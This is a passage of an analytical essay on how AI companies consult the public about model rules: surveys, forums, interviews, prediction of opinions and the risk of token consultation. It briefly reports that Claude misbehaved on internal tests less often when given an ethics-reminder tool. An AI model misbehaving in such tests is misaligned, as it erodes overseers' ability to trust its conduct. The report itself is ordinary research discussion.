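In January 2026 OpenAI published more of what the participants had told it. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) is a dataset of 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria for a good response, some supplied by the researchers and some written by participants. For a question about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, participants wanted evidence from real trials and arguments on both sides, and they didn't want the model to hint that poorer people are lazy. Some criteria conflict. For a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to include relevant Islamic context and another is to avoid religious commentary unless the user requests it. A shorter version keeps up to four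 compatible criteria for each request, and the researchers say this selection often favours the dominant views among participants.

A follow-up study tested the criteria with 982 people, including 685 of the original participants. When the criteria scored one response higher than another, individuals preferred that response a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The criteria matched the crowd's average ranking in about 75% of comparisons. They are therefore a reasonable guide to a group's preferences but a poor guide to any one member's.

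CoVal did not itself change any rules, and the researchers stress that the criteria represent participants' views rather than OpenAI's. OpenAI had said it could only be sure its proposals reflected what people wanted by going back and asking them. Hitzig and colleagues did go back to the 685 original participants, but asked them to rank new responses rather than judge the proposed rules.

### Forums, interviews and private meetings

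Other consultations have been more in-depth or reached more people, but their effects on rules are harder to see. In October 2023 Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held an online forum about AI chatbots with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants discussed questions such as how human-like a chatbot should be, and answered the same survey before and after. Meta held a second forum on AI in 2024. The following year the Stanford lab organised an industry-wide forum on AI agents with participants in the United States and India. The companies involved included Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal.

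These forums show how people's opinions change when they have time to discuss a subject, which a quick survey can't do. But it is hard to trace any particular rule for a company's models to the discussions. Organizers of such forums usually ask participants to rate the event, but someone can enjoy a weekend of discussion and still object to the rules a company adopts afterwards.

Anthropic's largest exercise was a set of interviews with about 81,000 Claude users in December 2025. An AI interviewer asked them how they used AI and what they hoped and feared it would do. The interviews included only Claude users who were willing to talk to an AI. The people most worried about the technology were probably the least likely to take part, as the German survey on AI-run discussions suggests.

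The interviews also focused more on people's hopes and fears for AI than on the rules Claude should follow. When Anthropic announced its new constitution in January 2026, it said it had sought feedback from external experts and from earlier Claude models. The announcement doesn't mention the interviews or any other consultation with the general public.

Anthropic has since put more emphasis on meetings with religious and philosophical thinkers. Its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes discussions with members of more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company hopes these discussions might inform the constitution, the values it trains into Claude and the behaviour it tests. The Cosmos Institute counts more than a dozen such gatherings and reports that some participants received bound copies of the constitution. According to attendees in Scientific American's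 *The pope is warning about AI*, Anthropic intended its March meetings to help refine the constitution.

The most concrete result so far concerns how Claude keeps to its values rather than what they are. In one session, scholars of neuroscience and character discussed how a mentor can act as an external conscience. Anthropic then gave Claude a tool it could use during a task to get a brief reminder of its ethical commitments. On several internal tests, Claude misbehaved markedly less often with the tool, although the company doesn't yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from pausing to think. This is an example of information value, because the company learned something from experts and used it.

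The meetings also gave Anthropic a chance to influence its guests. Elizabeth Dias interviewed 20 of the thinkers involved for a New York Times article of 29 September, which the Salt Lake Tribune reprinted as *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026). Anthropic had invited dozens of scholars from around the world. Many had to sign agreements not to reveal its unpublished research and had to keep key parts of many conversations confidential.

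One purpose of the meetings was to raise the possibility that AI models are conscious. Many guests arrived sceptical and left willing to take the idea seriously, and at least a few were fully persuaded. If these guests later advise Anthropic on how its constitution should describe Claude's nature, their advice will partly reflect what the company told them.

Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame who took part in the process, told the Associated Press that she was impressed by how rigorously Anthropic engaged with religion, compared with other technology companies she had talked to. Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026), which carries the interview, also quotes doubts from Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan. He argues that treating religions as sources of moral principles favours those that centre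 on scripture and distorts those whose followers don't see them mainly as systems of ethics.

Sullivan's praise can't show how other members of her faith would react, and the confidentiality rules make it hard for those members to find out what anyone said on their behalf.

The table compares the exercises.

| Exercise | Participants | Known effect on rules | What participants could learn about the result | Measure of legitimacy or acceptance |
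|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public constitution, 2023 | 1,002 American adults | A research model, and one principle in Claude 3's constitution | Published results | None reported |
| OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Some changes adopted, others deferred or rejected | Published results, but no check of the final proposals | None reported |
| CoVal, 2026 | The same people, plus 297 new ones in the follow-up | None directly | A public dataset | None, only a test of how well the criteria predict preferences |
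| Stanford's forums with Meta and other companies, 2023–2025 | 1,545 people in the first forum on AI | Hard to trace | Published results | Ratings of the event |
| Anthropic's user interviews, 2025 | About 81,000 Claude users | None announced | Published results | None reported |
| Anthropic's meetings with scholars, 2025–2026 | Dozens of scholars and clergy | An experimental reminder tool, but no announced change to the constitution | A company post, with many details confidential | None reported |
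| Moral graph, by Klingefjord and colleagues | 500 Americans | None | Each person saw where their own value ended up | A survey of participants |

Publishing results is different from telling participants about them, and only the moral graph study clearly showed each participant what happened to their own contribution.

### How much was left to learn?

The survey was informative even though the answer was reassuring, because OpenAI couldn't have known in advance that agreement would be about 80%. But asking the same questions again now would rarely change a decision, so the case for regularly consulting people about rules they already support has to rest mainly on reasons other than the information it provides.

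An average agreement of 80% can come from very different patterns of opinion. Suppose 1,000 people judge ten rules. If 800 people support each rule, a majority supports all ten, and a company that follows the majority would change nothing. If instead everyone supports eight of the rules and opposes the other two, average agreement is still 80%, but the company has found two rules that nobody wants. OpenAI's results fall between these cases, because disagreement was concentrated in a few subjects. The survey was most informative about those subjects, and asking more about them could still be worthwhile.

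The figure also depends on the model that applied the rules. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-5 Thinking had already learned from data about human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the Model Spec. It may have agreed with participants partly because of that training, rather than because the Model Spec matches what they want. A different model, or an employee reading the same rules, might have ranked the responses differently.

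Agreement can also be high because the statements are vague. In the public constitution project, the typical statement had about 75 percentage points more support than opposition, as it would if 85% agreed and 10% disagreed. But Klingefjord and colleagues point out that one of the resulting principles was to choose the response with "the most good qualities". Few people would vote against that, and it gives a developer almost no guidance. Huang and colleagues accept that people who agree on a principle may still disagree about how to apply it.

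OpenAI avoided this problem by asking about specific responses, but its method may have missed disagreements for another reason. It chose the requests in advance, based on principles already in the Model Spec, such as expressing uncertainty and avoiding erotica, and language models wrote the candidate responses. A participant who mainly wanted chatbots to remind people to take breaks could say so only if one of the requests covered that subject. High agreement may therefore show that people like OpenAI's answers to the requests it chose, without showing much about which requests they would have chosen themselves.

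Survey participants could write their own criteria, but only the person who wrote each one saw and rated it. On Polis, other participants could vote for a new idea and show that it had wide support. This more open process produced a text that shared only about half its concepts with Anthropic's. We can't compare this directly with OpenAI's 80%, because leaving an idea out is different from disagreeing with it, but it suggests that people raise more new subjects when they can set the agenda.

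The choice of requests may also have made agreement look lower than it is. OpenAI deliberately picked cases where the ideal response was a matter of opinion. Most people who ask a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet want much the same thing, so agreement across all ordinary uses is probably above 80%.

Such a survey would be more informative if people chose some of the questions, but a developer would not learn from it how people respond to the consultation itself.

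### Did participants think the process was legitimate?

The moral graph study is one of the few to have examined this question. An OpenAI programme on democratic input supported the study, and one of its three authors did most of his work on it while at OpenAI. Participants were representative of Americans in age, sex and political affiliation, and each chose one of three questions that a chatbot might receive. The questions came from a Christian girl asking whether to have an abortion, a parent whose son won't do his homework, and someone asking about the weapons carried by the rioters of 6 January 2021.

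A chatbot then interviewed each participant about what they would pay attention to when answering, and summarised this as a "values card". Next, participants read short stories, written by GPT-4, in which someone moved from one value to another. They said whether that person had become wiser. When a majority thought so, the researchers recorded the second value as wiser than the first in that context. The moral graph is the resulting network of values. A typical participant finished in 15 minutes.

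Afterwards, 89.1% felt that the process had represented them well, 70.3% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2% had gained respect for other participants. For comparison, the researchers ran two exercises on Polis with 300 Americans each, one using the question from the public constitution project and the other using the question about abortion. The moral graph scored higher than Polis on every relevant survey question.

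This is evidence that people can feel well represented in a short online process about a divisive subject. But everyone in the comparison had a say, so it can't show what having a say adds. The two methods also differed in many ways. One gave people a conversation about their lives, while the other had them vote on strangers' statements. People might prefer the conversation even if neither method made them more willing to accept a rule.

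The finding that 89% thought the result fair is hard to interpret because Klingefjord and colleagues describe it in two ways. In the main text, they report showing participants their own value alongside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, then asking whether their own value had ended up in a fair position. In an appendix, they instead describe the 89% as the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed putting the winning value ahead of their own. The appendix version would directly measure losers' consent, but the main-text version could include many people who were pleased with where their value had ended up.

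Neither version concerns how a model behaves. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't ask whether they had consulted an appropriate group, and that a full test of legitimacy would have to include what the public thinks of models trained on the graph. A participant might approve of a value called "informed autonomy" and still dislike how a chatbot applies it when her daughter asks about an abortion.

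The method may also have produced some of the agreement the survey measured. The researchers designed GPT-4's stories to make each change of values seem like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they say they don't yet know how far a convincing story can sway people. They also left out links between values when participants could not agree, though this affected only about 4% of cases.

A transcript in the appendix shows how misunderstanding can also produce agreement. One participant began by saying that abortion was murder, and the chatbot later summarised her value as helping users to follow their religious beliefs. She objected that this would have ChatGPT encourage people to follow false religions. The chatbot assured her that the card would guide only ChatGPT's conversations with her, and she accepted it for use with fellow Christians. But the project aimed to combine everyone's values into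 a shared guide for a model, so she had agreed to something different from what the researchers were building. A survey asking whether she felt well represented would not have revealed the misunderstanding.

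## If a model can predict people's answers, is there still a moral reason to ask them?

Suppose an AI company has a model that predicts what any group of people would say about how a chatbot should behave, including the comments they would write and the subjects they would raise unprompted. The company knows the predictions are always right, so it would learn nothing from a survey. Suppose also that nobody would feel better for having answered one. If the company follows the predictions and asks nobody, has it wronged anyone?

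If it has, developers owe people a say whatever its effects. If it hasn't, the case for consulting them will weaken as predictions improve.

### How well can models predict what people would say?

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) describes a digital proxy that can identify a person's political preferences at least as well as she can and votes for her in real time. Some results suggest that such a proxy may soon be possible. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) tested six language models on predicting people's choices between policies from the programmes of the Brazilian politicians Lula and Bolsonaro. The models were more accurate than predictions based only on political orientation in 21 of 24 comparisons. For left-wing participants choosing policies from Lula's programme, every model was right at least 80% of the time, compared with 71% for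 political orientation alone. Fulay and colleagues used a model that predicted their participants' views with similar accuracy (82%).

Such figures can make prediction look easier than it is. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested "digital twins", language models that were each given one person's answers to more than 500 questions and then answered new questions as that person would. Two earlier studies had found that twins matched people's answers 85% and 88% as accurately as people matched their own when asked again. Peng and colleagues ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes and scored each twin by how close it came to the person's real answer. Answering 6 instead of 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, for example, scores 83%. The twins averaged 75%, as did models given only 14 facts about each person, such as age, income and party, while random answers averaged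 63%. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged only 0.20.

A company consulting the public cares more about groups than individuals, but the twins' errors did not cancel out across the group. Their average answer was typically about a third of a standard deviation from the human average, which Peng and colleagues calculate is roughly as inaccurate as asking ten people.

A model can predict the whole spread of a group's answers at once instead of simulating respondents one by one. Gong and Sanders (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, tested this method against a large American survey and found that it was consistently more accurate and cost less. Its errors also followed a more regular pattern, so a pollster could better anticipate which predictions to distrust.

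Newer models still predict people's answers to contested questions poorly. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including two versions of GPT-6, to play 640 South Koreans answering eight policy questions. The models' results differed from those of real surveys by 23 to 31 percentage points on average. In 110 comparisons where one demographic group favoured a policy more than another, the main model identified the right group 49 times and the wrong one 51 times, with ten ties.

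Jang and colleagues also simulated a 2017 panel of South Korean citizens who spent three days discussing whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among the real panel members who took a side, support for resuming rose from 57% at the start to 59% at the end. For the simulation, the researchers built 498 agents from the records of real survey respondents. The agents' initial support ranged from 29% to 89%, depending on the model, but with all six models a majority opposed resuming by the end. Results were similar when the agents could not see each other's arguments, which means that much of the apparent persuasion did not come from discussion.

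A company that relied on predictions today would therefore have to keep asking real people so that it could find the errors. That is a good reason to ask, but it depends on the information people provide, so it would disappear if the predictions became perfect. Innerarity (2023), in *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy*, questions whether better data and more computing power would ever be enough for algorithms to take over politics.

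The experiment by Anthis and colleagues is closer to something a company might use. Its 746 participants helped divide AI safety budgets among four priorities in three ways. They joined a discussion with four AI agents, had an agent interview them and then speak for them in the discussion, or gave their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. Average satisfaction on a 10-point scale was 7.6 when participants joined the discussion themselves, 6.9 when an agent spoke for them, and 6.1 when the single AI wrote the policy. On a longer questionnaire, having an agent closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and joining in person, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

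These agents asked people for their views first, so the experiment doesn't show how people would react to a company that didn't ask. It does suggest that people care about more than accuracy. Most participants thought their agent had represented them accurately, and perceived accuracy explained almost none of their preference for taking part. One said, "it felt like I had no agency in the discussion". But this preference doesn't show that people have a right to take part.

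### What could a perfect prediction leave out?

A king who always does what his subjects want is still a king. Kolodny (2014), in *Rule Over None II*, likewise denies that the case for democracy is that it gives people what they want. For Kolodny, democracy is an important part of a society whose members relate to one another as equals, and a procedure that gives anyone a say should give everyone an equal say. For an AI company, the argument would be:

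1. People have a complaint when others hold power over them and they have no equal share in it.
2. A company that writes the rules for a widely used model holds power over its users.
3. Following perfect predictions gives users no share in that power, because the company could stop following them whenever it liked.
4. Users therefore have a complaint even if the company does exactly what they want.

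Other philosophers reach similar conclusions for different reasons. Thomas Christiano points out that people disagree about what it means to treat everyone's interests equally, and that each person's view tends to favor their own interests. He thinks only an equal share in the decision lets everyone see that they count equally. Daniel Viehoff compares citizens to friends, who shouldn't let one friend's greater power settle what they do together. Marmor (2005) argues in *Authority, Equality and Democracy* that fairness requires distributing political power equally.

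Christiano's point about disagreement still applies when predictions are perfect. A model could predict what each of 500 million users would say, but somebody would still have to choose a rule for combining their answers. The scoring rule in Anthropic's public constitution project could exclude a statement that 79% of people supported. Anthropic could predict which rule people would prefer, but it would then need another rule to combine those preferences. Real votes have the same problem. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) notes that every democratic procedure rests on assumptions that some of the people affected could reasonably reject.

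The second premise is the easiest to attack, because a company's power over its users depends on whether they can leave. Steingrüber and Baum imagine an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat. If its user can easily switch to another assistant or buy meat at a shop, nobody has coerced her, any more than a vegan supermarket coerces its customers. If everyone has to shop through that assistant, she has a much stronger complaint. The argument from equal standing is therefore strongest when an employer or a government office requires people to use one model, or when all the leading models follow the same rule.

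Steingrüber and Baum suggest that society could prevent coercion by ensuring that people can always choose between models with different values. That would work for political tone or eating meat, but it would defeat the purpose of a rule against helping to build weapons, which protects people only if no available model will help. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that private power exercised through automated decisions about jobs, loans and bail needs a justification, but not necessarily the kind that a state needs.

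Another argument for asking is that consent is something a person does, so predicting it is not the same as getting it. A man who is certain that his partner would agree to marry him is not engaged until he asks and she says yes. Dai helps to explain this by distinguishing two ways of thinking about people. A perfect copy loses nothing if a person is a system that turns information into decisions, but if a person is someone who decides what to want and acts on it, the copy describes a decision that nobody has made.

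In *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri (2024) applies a similar idea to companies' AI constitutions, arguing that they lack authority because no political community wrote them. Abiri adds in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) that a company can improve its procedures but can't use them to replace public authorship. However, Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean perceived legitimacy, so this is partly a claim about what the public will accept. The argument also counts against surveys, because a thousand respondents don't write the rules and can't consent for the millions of people nobody asked.

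People can also change their answers in the process of answering. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, people moved an average of 15.4 percentage points of their budget after taking part in the discussion, and 13.9 points after an agent took part for them. The difference is small, but a participant who has heard the arguments knows why she changed her mind. A perfect model could predict the view someone else would reach after three days of discussion, and the company could act on it without holding the discussion. She would then live under a rule she opposes today because she would have supported it after more thought, and it would be strange to give her that reason when she never had the chance to think it through.

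People can have a power even if a model can perfectly predict how they will use it. A voter who has supported the same party for 40 years is predictable, but the party still needs her vote. If officials replaced an election with a perfect forecast, the same party would win that day, but it would no longer need her vote. People would also lose the power to refuse to answer. The Germans who avoided AI-run discussions because they distrusted AI kept their views to themselves. A predictor would have filled in their answers anyway.

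### The case that nobody has been wronged

Some philosophers think that democracy is only a tool. Richard Arneson argues that nobody has a right to power over other people unless giving them that power produces the best results. Jason Brennan argues that people have a right to competent government, and that a country could justly give more political power to people who know more. Their reasoning can be put like this:

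1. A vote is a small amount of power over other people.
2. Only good results can justify giving anyone power over others.
3. People therefore have a right to a vote only if their voting leads to better results.
4. When predictions are perfect, asking people cannot improve the results, so nobody has a right to a say.

This argument applies equally to voters and companies, because a voter who wants chatbots to refuse all questions about abortion is trying to impose that rule on everyone else. But it also gives the company no special reason to follow its predictions of public opinion. If the public is badly informed about a medical question, the company should do what doctors recommend, however accurately it can predict the public's view.

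Experts disagree too, especially about ethics, but they might be able to decide without a vote. Steingrüber and Baum mention a rule that weighs each moral view by how likely it is to be right. Suppose there is a 70% chance that refusing a request is slightly better than answering it, by 1 point, and a 30% chance that it is much worse, by 5 points. The expected value of refusing is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8, so under this rule the model should answer. But someone still has to choose the probabilities and points, and people who disagree about abortion would disagree about those too.

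Defenders of equal standing reject the second premise. They think power can be unjust even when its results are good, as with the kindly king. Estlund, who calls rule by the wise "epistocracy", allows that there may be no fully satisfactory answer to its defenders. Landa and Pevnick (2018), in *What Could Justify Representative Democracy*, find that equality alone doesn't make a compelling case for representative government, because elected officials have far more power than other citizens, although it does give people a reason to prefer versions with equal votes. An AI company could say that its staff are in the same position as elected officials, but users can't vote out a company's board the way citizens can vote out their officials.

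Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, argues that broader public participation in AI does not meet any real demand for legitimacy, overlaps with existing institutions, and uses so many resources that it leads to injustice. Himmelreich also argues that it overlooks moral problems, creates new ones, and is the wrong response to the injustices its supporters care about. Himmelreich would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

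The objection about resources gets stronger as predictions improve. If a company already knows what people would say, answering its questions takes time they could have used for something else, and those with the least free time give up the most. The strength of the objection about overlap depends on the country. If a legislature has already decided how chatbots may treat children, a company doesn't need to hold a vote on it, but where no public body has decided, the company decides alone without a vote.

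In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight arguments against democratising AI that they consider plausible but mistaken, though they accept that democratisation may have drawbacks. Himmelreich and Kolodny may still hold similar views about who should decide. Someone who wants citizens to share power equally has good reason to prefer a law passed by an elected parliament to a company's survey.

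People might also choose to let a machine represent them. Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* cites a 2021 survey in which 51% of Europeans and more than 75% of Chinese respondents supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, compared with 40% of Americans and 31% of Britons. If people authorised a predictor to speak for them and could withdraw that permission, the argument from consent would be much weaker. But someone would first have to ask them for permission. Predicting that they would give it isn't enough, for the same reason that the man in the earlier example isn't yet engaged.

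### What about patients who can't answer?

Doctors already face a version of this problem when a patient is unconscious and has left no instructions. They usually ask a relative what the patient would have wanted, but a 2006 review found that relatives and other representatives correctly predicted the patient's wishes only about 68% of the time. In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a computer program that would predict the patient's wishes from those of similar people. Ten years later, Brian Earp and colleagues suggested training a language model on the patient's own writing. Critics object that statistical prediction treats the patient as a member of a category and ignores her own reasons. This objection is close to Dai's distinction between two ways of thinking about people.

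This debate is about patients who can't speak for themselves. If a patient is awake and able to decide, her surgeon needs her consent even if he is certain she will give it. This is probably the clearest everyday case of a duty to ask someone a question whose answer you already know. But the surgeon has to ask because the patient can refuse, and if she does, he must not operate. If he asked for her opinion and then operated whatever she said, asking would not make the operation any more acceptable.

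Consent to surgery is a poor comparison for consent to an AI model's hard rules, because an operation affects one person's body while the rules apply to everybody. If each of 500 million users could veto any rule, there would probably be no rules left. Steingrüber and Baum raise a related worry, that the values everyone accepts may be too few to govern an AI model. Asking for consent makes more sense when a choice affects only one user. A company that knows which tone a user prefers could reasonably use it by default, but should still let her change it.

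The medical case also differs because a prediction replaces a relative's guess about a patient who can't answer, while for most users it would replace answers they could give themselves. The medical case is a better guide for people a company can't ask, such as those who will live with the effects of its models decades from now. Even then, a company may have a commercial interest in the answer, while a relative usually wants what the patient would have wanted.

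### Do these arguments support a survey or a vote?

Most arguments for giving people a say are arguments for giving them decision control. The table compares what a binding vote and a survey the company can ignore would each achieve if the company could already predict the results.

| Argument | Survey the company can ignore | Binding vote |
|---|---|---|
| Equal standing | Leaves the company with all the power | Gives power to users, if everyone has an equal vote |
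| Authorship and consent | Respondents offer suggestions, but the company writes the rules | The majority chooses the rules, but the minority has not consented to them |
| Changing one's mind | Helps, if people have time to think and hear other views | Helps on the same condition |
| Power to refuse | People can refuse only to answer | People can reject the rules |
| Good results | No reason to hold one | No reason to hold one |

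The arguments from equal standing and the power to refuse are among the strongest, but they don't justify a survey that gives people no power over the decision. A king who holds a weekly audience and then does as he pleases has as much power as one who never listens. If these arguments are sound, a company that consults people but keeps the final decision hasn't given them what it owes them, even if it listens carefully.

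Consultation can give people a chance to change their minds, which is a reason to consult them even if they have no power over the decision. But this reason applies only if the consultation gives them time to think and arguments to consider, as a mini-public does. A school or a public debate could also help people think about AI without any company asking for their views, so this is more a reason for public discussion than for developers to consult their users.

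The duty to hear a defendant seems to be a better example of a claim to be heard but not to decide. Most people would object to a judge who skipped the defence because a model had already predicted every word of it, even though the defendant has no power over the verdict. This is partly because judges who could skip hearings whenever they felt certain would sometimes be wrong. But the defendant also seems to have a right to answer an accusation in person. A company that sets general rules isn't accusing anyone, so this right would apply more naturally to a user it has banned than to the public.

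In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) suggest another reason to involve real people. They argue that AI companies and governments would be more willing to slow down if each could trust that its rivals were doing the same, which requires a witness they all find credible. Evaluators who work for the companies can't fill that role, so Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly independent of both companies and governments. Its members could credibly tell outsiders what they had seen, which a company's own predictor couldn't do. But this reason still depends on the information that members give outsiders, and an assembly that the company chose and managed would have much the same credibility problem as its predictor.

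## When is it deceptive to consult people to win their acceptance, and what prevents it?

Token consultation is deceptive because it falsely implies that people's views could change a decision. A hearing is not deceptive if the company admits that it comes too late to change the decision, even if the company hopes it will make the decision more popular. But a company that is honest about how much influence people have can still use a hearing to weaken opposition to a bad decision. The most promising safeguards let outsiders check what the company did with people's answers, though researchers have tested few of them directly.

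### Can an authority buy acceptance with a hearing?

If people think a decision is fairer after a hearing that can't affect it, an authority can win some acceptance without giving anything up. Lind, Kanfer and Earley saw this danger in their own results. MacCoun quotes their warning that if voice makes a procedure seem fairer even when the experimenter openly says the goal is final, the effect should be stronger when an authority hides that nobody's input counts.

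In 1985, the psychologist Ronald Cohen raised a similar objection about workplaces. Employers and employees have conflicting interests, for example over pay. Cohen argued that employers may offer limited participation as a "strategic device to induce loyalty and commitment". Employees who feel heard might then stop pressing for higher pay. Critics call this false consciousness, a Marxist term for mistaken beliefs that lead people to accept arrangements that harm them.

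MacCoun calls procedural fairness a double-edged sword because the wish to be heard helps people with different interests cooperate but also makes them easier to exploit. For example, the lawyers in one injury case had agreed on a settlement without their clients present. The plaintiff's lawyer feared that she would reject it because she wanted her day in court. The judge put on a robe, called her into an empty courtroom and sat her in the witness chair. She told her story and then accepted the settlement.

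Businesses can also save money when people accept their decisions. An insurance executive once asked MacCoun and another researcher how to make meetings with claimants more formal, so that fewer of them would contest the company's decisions. In a survey of 996 people who had lost their jobs, Lind and three colleagues found that decisions to sue were more closely associated with how people were treated during the dismissal than with how much money a lawsuit might bring. They estimated that employers could save $13,200 per dismissal if workers saw their treatment as honest and respectful. An employer could pursue those savings by treating workers honestly and respectfully, or by only appearing to do so.

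However, critics can use the charge of false consciousness to dismiss people's satisfaction as a mistake whenever they dislike the outcome. The plaintiff may have cared more about telling a judge what happened than about getting a larger payment. In a New Jersey arbitration programme that MacCoun helped to evaluate, both plaintiffs and defendants rated telling their side of the story as more important than winning. Hearings don't pacify everyone, either. In a survey of union members, those who thought the procedure was fair were generally more likely to accept a supervisor's decision, but this wasn't true of members who identified strongly with an ethnic minority and weakly with American society.

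MacCoun suggests checking whether people's beliefs about a procedure match how it works, which doesn't require judging whether the outcome was just. An AI company could ask respondents how likely their answers were to change a rule, then compare their estimates with what it did. If they put the chance at 40% and the company had already settled every rule, some of their goodwill probably comes from a false belief about their influence.

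To find out whether it had misled people about their influence, the company would need to ask them before announcing the result. Tyler, Huo and Lind reported in 1999 that people assessing a procedure in advance cared mainly about getting the best outcome, but afterwards judged it by how well they had been treated. A satisfaction survey at the end of a consultation is therefore a poor way to detect this kind of deception.

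### When does a consultation become deceptive?

A company that has already settled a rule can deceive people without saying anything false. For instance, if it asks for their views by a deadline just before it announces the rule, the timing suggests that their answers will affect it. The judge's robe and the witness chair may have worked the same way. Nobody had to tell the plaintiff that her testimony would count, because the setting implied it.

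A promise to "consider every comment" can be technically true and still mislead people, for example if a language model condenses 50,000 comments into one page and no one checks what it left out. In Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* (2026), Beth Simone Noveck, who trains public servants in consulting citizens, argues that such summaries are never neutral because they determine which views officials see. She wants people to be able to trace a summary back to the original comments and challenge how it represents them.

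A company that tells the truth but benefits from people's optimism is harder to judge. The students who commented on a goal they knew was final still reported more control than students who never spoke. A company that expects people to overestimate their control in this way and says nothing hasn't lied, but it benefits from a mistake it could try to correct. A useful test is whether people would still think as well of the decision if they knew everything the company knows about how it was made.

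Deception also wrongs the people who take part, because they decide to give their time based on false information. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, argue that people can't properly consent to take part without enough information, and that participation is meaningful only if they can also shape the result. A teacher who spends a weekend commenting on a rule might have declined if she had known the company would not change it.

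But Cohen's objection still applies when everybody knows the truth. Suppose a company announces that its chatbot will keep encouraging long conversations because they are profitable, and invites users to say how they feel about it. The company has deceived nobody, but users who feel better for having spoken may complain less to journalists or legislators. In 1952, the sociologist Erving Goffman described how con artists "cool the mark out" by helping the victim of a swindle accept the loss and go home quietly. He saw something similar in shops' complaint departments. Users would need real influence, or a regulator that could overrule the company, because more honesty about their influence would not solve this problem.

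### Arnstein's ladder and participation-washing

The best-known way to classify participation is by how much power it gives people. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on American urban policy, described a ladder of eight rungs. The bottom two are manipulation and therapy, in which officials try to educate or "cure" citizens. Above them are informing, consultation and placation, which Arnstein called tokenism. Citizens have real power only on the top three: partnership, delegated power and citizen control. *The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) cites research that usually places the users of AI systems no higher than informing or consultation.

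By this standard, almost every consultation by an AI company is tokenism. But the ladder measures only how much power people have, so a survey that openly gives people no control is on the same rung as one that falsely promises to follow their answers. As the term is used here, only the survey with the false promise is token consultation.

Critics of AI development make a related complaint about "participation-washing". According to *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025), Mona Sloane and colleagues object that developers benefit at participants' expense and manufacture consent for undemocratic decisions. Abeba Birhane and colleagues support involving affected communities but warn about tokenism and unequal power. Ajmani and colleagues cite a review in which many projects tried to "fix" participants' opinions rather than engage with them, which is close to what Arnstein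 meant by therapy.

One reply is that limited consultation can still do some good, as when OpenAI's survey drew attention to indirect signs of suicidal intent. Mushkani and colleagues accept that the need for technical oversight or legal accountability may limit participation in fields such as healthcare. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, argue that comparing an organisation with current practice is often more helpful than comparing it with an ideal, and that trying to do too much at once can backfire.

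This reply works as long as the company describes the exercise accurately, so that people know what they are being offered. If the company says that a survey gives the public democratic control over AI, the charge of participation-washing is fair.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

The simplest safeguard is to tell people in advance what they can change. The evidence for it is indirect, but the reactions of the students who commented on a goal they knew was fixed suggest that people can still feel goodwill when they are told the limits of their influence. Telling them may reduce that goodwill, which gives a company a reason to be vague.

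A promise to respond is easier to check than a promise to listen, because anyone can see whether a response appeared. *Myth*, by Involve, a British organisation that promotes public participation, describes such a promise as central to citizens' assemblies, with the government committing to answer the recommendations before it knows what they will be. This is a practitioner's account of good practice, not evidence that governments keep the promise.

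If the authority rejects any of the advice, its response should also explain why. Goovaerts, De Fine Licht and Marien, in *Decision Acceptance in Times of Participatory Political Decision-Making*, cite research from 2021 in which giving reasons for a decision made even the losing side more willing to accept it. They expect that politicians can limit the harm of rejecting a mini-public's advice by showing that they considered it, and designed two survey experiments in Belgium to test this. Rejecting advice is probably harder to explain than an ordinary unpopular decision, because everyone can see the alternative that other citizens preferred.

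Poor reasons can also win acceptance. MacCoun mentions work on "placebic explanations", which are empty justifications for a disadvantaged group's position that members of the group readily accept. People with a serious grievance may be harder to satisfy. In one study, patients and relatives who took legal action over medical treatment considered fewer than 15% of the explanations they received satisfactory. That figure may be too low, because the study left out people who received a good explanation and decided not to sue.

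A rise in acceptance therefore can't show that an explanation was honest. A more useful test is whether someone could prove the explanation wrong. If a company says it rejected a proposal on erotica because it can't yet verify users' ages, people can raise the proposal again once the company can verify them. They have no such way to hold the company to its explanation if it says only that it had to balance many considerations.

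Publishing participants' own recommendations and reasons also helps, because outsiders can then compare them with the final rules. *Public trust in advisory mini-publics* (Himmelroos, Jäske and Setälä, 2025) reports a survey experiment with 2,992 Finns about a real citizens' jury on climate policy. People who read the jury's recommendations and reasons trusted it more. Learning that university researchers had organised the jury or that its members had heard from experts did not raise trust among the public as a whole, although some details of this kind raised it among critics of ambitious climate policy.

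A company might therefore gain more by publishing what participants said than by describing how carefully it chose them. But the experiment measured trust in the jury, not in the ministry that commissioned it. If the ministry had rejected the jury's advice, people who had come to trust the jury might have been angrier than people who had never heard of it.

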